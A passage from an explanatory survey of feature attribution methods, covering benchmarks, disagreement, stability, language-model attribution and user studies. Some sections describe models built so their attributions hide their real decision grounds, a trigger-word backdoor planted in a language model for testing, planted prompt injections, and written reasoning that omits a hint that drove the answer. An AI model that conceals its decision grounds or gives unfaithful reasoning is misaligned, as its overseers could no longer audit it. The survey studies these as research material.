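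Ribeiro and colleagues supported their finding that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" by counting how often the word occurred in each class. The count shows that the shortcut exists in the data, but only changing the input can show that the model uses it. In their other famous example, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow because they had deliberately trained it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow. They wanted to see whether people would notice.

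The copyright tag and the word "Posting" were both visible in the inputs that people inspected, and both were obviously irrelevant once someone saw them. In the 2022 study, however, attributions could identify reliance on a visible signal only if the user already knew about that signal. We can't estimate from published discoveries how often attributions succeed, because nobody reports the times a developer looked at the heatmaps and missed a shortcut.

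### From planted features to ordinary models

Planted features may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that trojans create an unusually strong link between trigger and output, and that they gave every method images that already contained the trigger. Failure under these conditions is worrying, although they doubt it proves a tool worthless. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that such evaluations might not transfer to real-world use.

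Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the *XAI-Units* tasks, which allows a partial check on the results from handwritten networks. Integrated Gradients' error on cancelling inputs was 0.175 for the handwritten networks and 0.060 for the trained ones. For gradient times input, the error on OR fell from 3.287 to 0.066. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes vanish. Failures on a handwritten network can therefore exaggerate a method's weakness. But the trained networks did not follow the specification exactly, so their expected scores are less certain.

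The same problem affects the benchmark's image test, in which networks identify shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds were unrelated to the shapes, at least 94% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses more of the picture. The methods may also work less well on transformers, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

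Small differences in how a model is trained can greatly change how well an attribution method works on it. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. One version did this more reliably than the other. They then scored how much of the attribution fell on the trigger, with 1 as the best result. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00 on the more reliable version and 0.08 on the other. Sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and 0.06, and Integrated Gradients scored close to 0 on both. The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but a developer who had tested only the more reliable one would have trusted word removal far too much on the other.

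Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to examine the real model. The developer trains a model that has to use a known feature, then checks whether the method highlights that feature. A hospital worried about tags could do this with its own X-rays. The hospital has good reason not to rely on a method that misses the tag. Even if the method finds the tag, the hospital still needs a separate test for blur, because the methods in the 2022 study could find tags but missed blur.

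## Agreement between methods and stability under small changes

Many practitioners run several attribution methods on the same prediction and compare the results. They can also change the input slightly, retrain the model or rerun the method, and see whether the scores stay similar. These checks take less effort than training a special test model, and they don't need a known right answer.

### How often methods disagree

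Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign. The researchers turned these answers into measures for the top k features of two explanations, ranked by size without regard to sign:

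- feature agreement: the share of the k features that appear in both lists;
- rank agreement: the share that appear in both lists at the same position;
- sign agreement: the share that appear in both lists with the same sign;
- signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and sign.

If one explanation ranks income, age and debt as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks income, debt and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Users can also choose any set of features and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two explanations, or the share of feature pairs that both put in the same order.

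Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They used four datasets, which covered criminal defendants' risk scores (COMPAS, seven features), German loan applicants (20 features), news sentences and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants.

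Some of the measures need a comparison with chance. On COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. This is just below 0.75, the level under which the researchers counted a disagreement as non-trivial. The results for text are more informative. The researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a sentence, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings.

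For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

The researchers then showed 25 practitioners conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favours plausibility over faithfulness to the model. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

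Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86%. One participant mentioned trying to measure fidelity, or faithfulness to the model, but metrics for this also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that the number of metrics leaves users unsure how to proceed.

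### What a disagreement means

Correct attributions can differ, as the loan example showed, and can even rank features in opposite orders. Suppose a model's score is 3x₁ + x₂, the input is (0.1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give (0.3, 2), which ranks x₂ first. A small increase in x₁ would raise the score more than the same increase in x₂, but x₂ contributes more to the current score.

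The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this explanation. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both output slopes, agreed strongly. So did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply slopes by a distance. The strong disagreements were between these two pairs. The same pattern held for logistic regression, a model simple enough to interpret directly.

Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. One data scientist described a loan denial in which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one, and called this "a clear disagreement". Both signs could be correct if bankruptcies raise the risk score and the applicant has had none. The slope would be positive because a bankruptcy would make denial more likely, while the contribution relative to an average applicant would be negative because having no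 bankruptcies makes denial less likely.

Sarpong and Commey state that, in general, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a way of representing absent features, a path and a set of altered inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) addresses this problem by searching for regions of the input space in which explanations agree. Krishna and colleagues advise users to define the purpose of the explanation before choosing the method that serves it best.

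However, if two methods estimate the same quantity and their results differ, at least one result is wrong. This happened when KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values differed on the handwritten networks of Lee and colleagues.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an attribution is right. The gradient and occlusion both give (0, 0) for the loan applicant, although the score rose by a full point. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but cautions that methods that agree closely can all be wrong. Developers can also train models to produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to do this, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement.

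### Stability when the input changes

An attribution is stable if small changes to the input that preserve the prediction also leave the scores nearly the same. One common measure, max-sensitivity, looks for the largest change in the scores within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Suppose the two features of the loan model can take any value between 0 and 1. An applicant at (0.5, 0.24) has a score of 0.98, just below the cap, and the gradient is (1, 2). Raising savings to 0.26 brings the score to the cap, and the gradient drops to (0, 0). The gradient is unstable here, but it is correct, because the model's slopes have changed. The Integrated Gradients attributions change only from (0.50, 0.48) to (0.49, 0.51). Their max-sensitivity is low, but the two features have switched order, so they would be unstable under a rank-based measure.

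Averaging an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable. Sarpong and Commey report a proof by Yeh and others that, under certain conditions, this averaging does not increase infidelity. Making an attribution more stable therefore need not make it less faithful, at least if faithfulness means accuracy over a neighbourhood rather than at a single point.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested how stable four attribution methods are under image changes that cameras and software commonly cause. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which averages slopes at random points between a baseline and the input. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four networks, including one vision transformer. They altered each image in five ways: a 15-degree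 rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression.

The researchers compared the two maps only if the network gave the original and the altered image the same top class, because an attribution explains one particular prediction. If the network classifies a rotated dog as a wolf, the new map should look different, and that difference doesn't show that the attribution method is unstable. Without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs in some settings would have compared explanations of different predictions.

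That figure is weak evidence of how fragile image classifiers usually are. For CIFAR-10, the researchers enlarged tiny images sevenfold and kept an output layer meant for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For COCO, they attached a new output layer with 80 categories. They did no further training on either dataset, so the predictions were easy to change. On ImageNet, an average of 63% of the predictions stayed the same.

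The combined score for each remaining pair is the average of SSIM, a rank measure and an overlap measure. The rank measure rescales the rank correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2. The overlap measure is the number of entries that both maps place in their top 100, divided by the number that at least one map places there. The table gives the three measures for ImageNet and the combined score for each dataset, where 1 means identical maps.

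| Method | SSIM | Rank | Overlap | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

The rank column makes the other methods look more stable than they were, because 0.5 on this scale means no correlation. By the paper's formula, the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, compared with 0.93 for Grad-CAM. An overlap of 0.060 means that about 11 of the top 100 entries stayed the same.

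Grad-CAM led partly because its maps are coarse. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its 7 by 7 grid smooths out local disturbances. Rotation also puts detailed maps at a disadvantage. A faithful map should turn with the object, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts this as instability. The researchers acknowledge that rotating or shifting an image misaligns the maps. This may partly explain why they found lower stability under these changes than under changes in noise or brightness.

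The published figures also contradict each other. The paper gives 0.790 as the lowest Grad-CAM score of any network on ImageNet, but 0.722 as the average across networks. It also reports that shifting the image preserved at most 0.6% of predictions for any network and dataset. That would leave at most 240 pairs even from the 40,000 ImageNet photographs, but the smallest group reportedly contains 553. The ranking of the methods is more credible than the exact scores because it was the same on all three datasets.

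Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the attribution method, because the gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients (0.21) was about twice the largest difference between networks for any one method (0.09). *Position* (2026) argues that stability depends on the combination of model and method. It cites a medical imaging study in which XRAI gave the most repeatable maps on one network but performed differently on another. The 0.09 difference between networks is large enough that developers should measure stability on the network they plan to use.

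A stable map can still be wrong. A program that highlighted the centre of every photograph would get a perfect score of 1 without using the network. If a classifier relies on a watermark, a map that always highlights the bird is stable but misleading. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their benchmark measures consistency, so a method that repeats the same error scores highly.

### Retrained models and repeated runs

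A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a different seed gives a different network. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts with different seeds. The 100 most accurate versions scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, and the difference between the best and worst of them was not statistically significant, so a developer would have no reason based on accuracy to prefer one over another.

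Such models can still have different attributions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep networks can assign the same label to every input and have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The reason is that a label depends only on which side of a threshold the output falls. Take two models that answer "yes" when their output is positive:

f = x₁ and g = x₁ · (2 + sin(100·x₂))

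The bracket is always positive, so the models f and g always give the same answer. But at the input (1, 0), the gradient of f is (1, 0) and the gradient of g is (2, 100). The study also found that attributions differed between networks trained with different random choices.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to explain models whose predictions agree. The explanations still differed, which the study attributes to the kind of model the developer chose. Patterns across many images may be steadier than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations between the attributions of different models were stable across seeds for two image networks, even though individual maps can vary.

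This variation can occur without any error, but it becomes a problem when someone reads one model's scores as facts about the world. If a bank retrains its model overnight, an applicant could get the same decision the next day but be given a different main reason for it.

LIME and KernelSHAP can also give different scores each time they are run on the same model and input, because both usually work from a random sample of altered copies. In the loan example, there are four possible copies, and the model outputs 0 only for the one with neither job nor savings. If LIME draws four copies at random, it misses that one 32% of the time. Every output in the sample is then 1, so LIME gives both features a score of 0 instead of equal positive scores. With 20 draws, the chance of missing that copy falls to 0.3%.

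Real inputs have far more combinations, but a user can reduce the sampling error by drawing more samples. Halving it usually takes four times as many. Krishna and colleagues found that scores from LIME and KernelSHAP stopped changing noticeably after about 500 samples for news sentences and 50 for photographs divided into patches. They used at least that many, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they measured. Anyone can check for this noise by running the method several times with different seeds and seeing whether the top features change.

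### Deliberately misleading attributions

An owner can build a model whose LIME and SHAP attributions look harmless while it decides on other grounds, as Slack and others did in 2020. An auditor therefore can't clear a model on its attributions alone and should also examine its decisions on real cases. Newer methods have not solved this problem. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still count manipulation among the common failures of attribution.

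## Attributions for large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit, and from it a probability, for every token in its vocabulary. The input can be thousands of tokens long, and each token the model writes is added to it. To explain a generated text, the user has to choose which output to explain and which parts of the input to score, whereas an image classifier has one obvious output and a fixed grid of pixels.

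### What to score and what to remove

The simplest output to explain is the logit of a single token. To explain a whole statement, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability that the model writes exactly those tokens:

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | context, question, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the answer, and the statement runs from rᵢ to rⱼ. The statement's probability is a product with one factor per token, so it shrinks with length. If each token in a 20-token statement has a probability of 0.9, the statement has a probability of about 0.12. The researchers therefore use the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and suit a linear model better.

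The formula keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed, which can hide a source's influence. Suppose the first sentence of an answer takes a date from a news article and the second repeats it. Deleting the article may barely affect the second sentence, because the model can copy the date from the first.

Scores for every token in a long document would be hard to read, so users often group tokens into larger features. *ContextCite* mainly uses sentences. *TracLLM* (2025) traces an output to sentences, passages or paragraphs. Larger groups mean fewer features to test, but a score for a paragraph doesn't show which of its words mattered.

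Language, like photographs, has no neutral baseline. Researchers can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder, or keeping its position but blocking the model's attention to it. Deleting "not" from "not safe" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning, while a placeholder may produce text unlike anything in the training data.

Removing each feature in turn takes one model run per feature, and each run takes longer as the text grows. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for long texts. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) left even the approximation KernelSHAP out of its tests on large language models because it required too much computation. Methods that use a backward pass need the same small number of passes regardless of text length.

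### Removing parts of the context

*ContextCite* applies the idea behind LIME to the context, the text a model receives along with a question, such as web pages from a search.

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list v of zeros and ones, with even chances for each source, and delete the sources marked 0.
3. Run the model on what remains and compute g(v), the log odds of the original statement.
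4. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and fit a linear function to the results. Its weights w are the scores.

The fit minimises

Σ (g(v) − b − w₁v₁ − … − w_d·v_d)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

The second term is the Lasso penalty, which sets most weights to exactly 0. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, even though there were three times as many unknowns as measurements, too many for an ordinary regression. This works only if few sources matter to the statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was the case for news summaries and question answering.

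LIME gives more weight to partial copies of the input that resemble the original, but *ContextCite* weights them all equally. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, each score is therefore the average effect of adding a source when about half of the others are missing. If two sentences state the same fact, both get credit, whereas deleting them one at a time would give both a score near 0. The scores may also reflect how the model responds to fragments, which can differ from how it used the full text.

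These scores show which sources caused a statement, whether or not those sources support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the statement. A model can also cite sources when asked, but these citations are meant to show support, and the model may not have used the passages it cites.

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the context to take over the model's response. Because they had planted the instructions themselves, they knew which text should receive the highest score, and it did in more than 95% of cases. This is a strong result, but an instruction to ignore everything else affects a response much more than an ordinary fact in an article does.

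Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, later compared attribution methods on newer models and ordinary contexts. They attributed the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets. They measured how far the log probability of a statement fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources. They also removed random sets of sources and checked whether the summed scores ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. Their reference for good attributions was a fit in the style of *ContextCite*, with many runs per example. AT2, a new method that learns from such runs, performed about as well as this reference and consistently beat both gradients and averaged attention weights.

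Both measures record what happens when sources are removed, which is what these fits learn to predict. They are a fair test for a user who wants to know what the model would have written without a certain passage, but they don't show that gradients are wrong about the effect of a small change. A practical experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers took 4,000 questions that each required facts from two passages, deleted the passages with low AT2 scores and asked again, and the answers improved.

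A linear fit also has no term for sources that matter only together, such as two passages that are useless without each other. *SPEX* (2025) searches for such combinations. According to its abstract, earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, and *SPEX* handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It reconstructed language model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score.

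### Why attention weights are not attributions

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, move information between tokens through attention. An attention head gives each token i that it can see from position j a weight Aⱼᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs

Oⱼ = Σ Aⱼᵢ · Vᵢ

where Vᵢ, the value, is the information the head takes from token i. Software can display the weights as a heatmap over the text, which looks just like an attribution.

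A token with a large attention weight may contribute little to the output. Suppose the values are single numbers, and a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value 0 and a weight of 0.1 to a token with value 10. The output is 1, and all of it comes from the token with the small weight. The weights are also the same whichever next word the user wants to explain, so they can't show why the model predicted "Arctic" over "desert". They leave out the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and Achtibat and colleagues note that researchers have located much of a model's factual knowledge there. In later layers, the information at a token's position is also already mixed with information from many other tokens.

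Attention rollout addresses the mixing by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, but it leaves out the values and the feed-forward layers. In the 2024 tests by Achtibat and colleagues on LLaMa 2, deleting words in the order given by rollout gave worse results than deleting them in a random order. Averaging the attention weights over all heads is also unreliable. In 2024 it performed nearly as well as *ContextCite* on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, and it was also inaccurate on Phi-3.5-Mini in the 2025 comparison.

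The weights do contain usable information. AT2 gives each head h in each layer l its own coefficient θ and scores a source s by

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · attentionₗₕ(s)

The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues learns a coefficient for each attention head by removing random parts of 2,000 training examples and measuring the effects. They estimate that this training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. Running removal experiments on each answer instead would take 32 runs per answer, so the training saves computation overall after about 2,000 answers. An attention map is therefore a good attribution only after someone has used removal experiments to find out which heads are reliable.

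### Passing relevance back through a transformer

AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. It starts with the logit of one token and passes that value back through the network as relevance. The usual rule splits relevance among the terms of a sum in proportion to their size, but attention also multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and the rule doesn't cover these products. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks.

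Achtibat and colleagues derived a rule for each kind of operation:

- sums: each term gets a share in proportion to its size;
- products: each factor gets an equal share;
- softmax: input zᵢ gets zᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is its softmax output and Rᵢ the relevance that arrived there;
- activation functions and normalisation: relevance passes through unchanged.

In the attention head example, a relevance of 1 at the output goes entirely to the second token, half to its value and half to its attention weight, and none goes to the token with the large weight. The half assigned to the attention weight then passes back through the softmax. Some of it can be lost there because softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are 0, and those weights can't be attributed to any input. The token scores therefore may not add up to the logit.

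This takes about as much computation as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a compact version, which multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified rules.

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by deleting tokens from the most relevant down and from the least relevant up, then measuring the area between the two curves. For next-word prediction with LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 10.9, CP-LRP 7.9, Integrated Gradients 4.1 and a random order about 0. CP-LRP is an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values.

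You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared the scores with those from leave-one-out, which occludes one token at a time. They used BERT, which classifies text rather than writing it. The table gives the correlation with leave-one-out and the gap between the two deletion curves, for single sentences from film reviews and for full reviews. Higher is better for both measures, but the gaps are comparable only within a column.

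| Method | Correlation, sentences | Correlation, reviews | Gap, sentences | Gap, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error, since CP-LRP skips that step and agrees better with leave-one-out. However, low agreement with leave-one-out is weak evidence against AttnLRP. On full reviews, AttnLRP and CP-LRP barely differ, and leave-one-out has less than half the curve gap of either. The verdict usually appears several times in a long review, so removing one word changes little, just as removing only the loan applicant's job changed nothing.

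Their mathematical objection doesn't depend on that choice of reference. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the program computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, splitting each product's score equally between its two factors gives (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6). Shapley values with a baseline of 0 are (8, 8, 8) in both cases. You et al. also built two small networks that had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their attention matrices in different orders, and the networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the multiplications, which prevents this reordering, but the example still shows that the scores depend partly on how the program is written.

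### Scoring features inside the model

Scoring a language model's internal features can be more informative than scoring words. Researchers can find these features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them 0 for any given text. Each number is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable theme. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which shows when it is active but not how it affects the output.

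In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked whether attributions can fill this gap. They used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 internal features at the model's seventh layer. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, on these features to predict whether a film review is positive. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 74% accurate. They tested the 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

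For each of these, they averaged the SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. They then ran a causal check called steering, in which they raised one internal feature at the last token, continued GPT-2's computation from the changed activations, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects across the 116 features. The size column ignores signs, and an asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

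| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of the weights | −0.011 | none |

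The attributions weakly predicted which internal features had large effects and did not reliably predict whether those effects were positive or negative. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Even this result is fragile. When the researchers steered at every token, SHAP's correlation for the neural network fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant. In repeated tests with 20 randomly chosen features, no result remained significant after the correction.

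For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. This supports the earlier warning that agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

### Why size and direction come apart

Xie and Al-Moubayed attribute the missing direction to averaging, and their formula for the linear probe suggests how this happens. The averaged SHAP value of internal feature j is

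Φⱼ = wⱼ · (x̄ⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is its weight in the probe, x̄ⱼ its mean activation in the evaluated sentences and μⱼ its mean in the 100 sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the two means are nearly equal, and chance largely decides which is greater. With a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.52, the score is −0.04. Another sample with a baseline mean of 0.48 would give +0.04. Raising the feature raises the probe's output in both cases.

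The size of the score is more informative than its sign, because internal features with large weights and widely varying activations tend to have larger chance differences. The raw weights keep their sign, which fits the finding that only they predicted direction. The correlation for size may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers raised each feature in proportion to its usual activation, so strongly active features tended to get both larger scores and larger increases.

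Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed set active internal features to 0 in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's SHAP values. The correlations for direction were weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, but better than the −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because SHAP explains the probe's output, while steering measures the effect on GPT-2's output. A probe can rely on an internal feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word.

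The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. After they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", a changed internal feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. After they deleted the only sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many internal features. Position may also explain the difference, because the added text was always at the end, next to the token where they read the activations, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

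The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and SHAP may do better or worse on those models.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than a list of scores, and it can describe a plan or a rule that highlighted words could not express. But the reasoning is also generated text, and it may omit some of what influenced the answer. For example, a model might choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint.

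Attribution methods can partly test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated each sentence of the reasoning as a source and measured how much the final answer depended on it. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and AT2 again predicted the effects of removing sentences about as well as methods fitted to many runs of the model. The experiment compared attribution methods and did not measure how often the model's reasoning was faithful. It also provides little evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

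If the answer stays just as likely whichever part of the reasoning is removed, it probably didn't depend on what the model wrote. A high score, which means that removing a part makes the answer less likely, is harder to interpret. For example, the sentence "so the shortest kick was 21 yards" will score highly simply because the answer repeats it, and the score doesn't show how the model arrived at 21.

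Scoring the user's question while holding the reasoning fixed could miss the hint's influence entirely, because the hint may affect the answer through the reasoning. A better test is to delete the hint, let the model reason again and see whether the answer changes. If it does and the original reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning left out a cause of the answer. This test works for any suspected influence, but someone has to suspect it first, as with the tests for spurious features.

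### Which methods outside users can run

Gradients and AttnLRP require a model's weights because they run a backward pass through the network. Sparse autoencoders require its internal activations, and steering also requires a way to change them. AT2 requires the attention weights or the internal states needed to recompute them. Outside users who can only send and receive text can't apply these methods to a commercial model. They could run them on an open model, but the scores would explain that model, not the commercial one.

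Removal methods need only repeated runs and some measure of the output. *SPEX*, for example, produced explanations for GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. *ContextCite* needs the probability that the model assigns to a text. If a service doesn't reveal this probability, a user can delete a passage, ask the question many times and count how often the model gives the same statement. This takes more runs and gives a rougher estimate, especially for long statements that the model rarely words the same way twice.

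## Experiments with people who use attributions

To measure how useful attributions are, researchers give people a task, show attributions to some of them and compare the results. Most experiments use one of four tasks:

- predicting what the model will output, which tests whether people have understood its behaviour;
- judging whether an output is right, which tests whether they can catch errors;
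- finding a fault in the model or its data, which tests whether attributions help with debugging;
- making a decision with the model's advice, which tests whether the final decisions improve.

An attribution method that helps people with one task may not help them with another. For example, someone who has learned that a classifier labels every animal on snow a wolf can predict its outputs, but still has to recognise a wolf to judge whether an output is right.

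### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the first of two tests, the participants

1. studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs;
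2. predicted its outputs for new inputs;
3. studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations;
4. predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In the second test, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited copy of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the study, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

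Across the two tests in 2020, LIME raised people's accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point, with an interval of −9 to 11. Four other kinds of explanation produced no significant gain on either dataset. LIME's gain on the census data may be due to chance, because the study compared ten combinations of method and dataset. If none had any effect, at least one would still produce a result this strong about 13% of the time. One of the other methods, which combined LIME with three more explanations, gained only 0.3 points on the census data.

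One film review shows how LIME can fail to help people predict a model's output. LIME gave weights below 0.04 to five words in the positive review, and its constant term was 0.91. After the researchers replaced several words, the model's output changed to negative. The weights gave no sign of this change, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that Hase and Bansal's participants always worked without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to the gain. They used different people for each condition. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed results from 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new images. The heatmaps appeared only with the study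 images, so they couldn't give away the answers.

The three pairs of classes were huskies and wolves, for which the classifier relied on the background; two families of leaves, which are hard for a layperson to tell apart by shape; and kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confused. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1.00 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a significant gain.

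| Map shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

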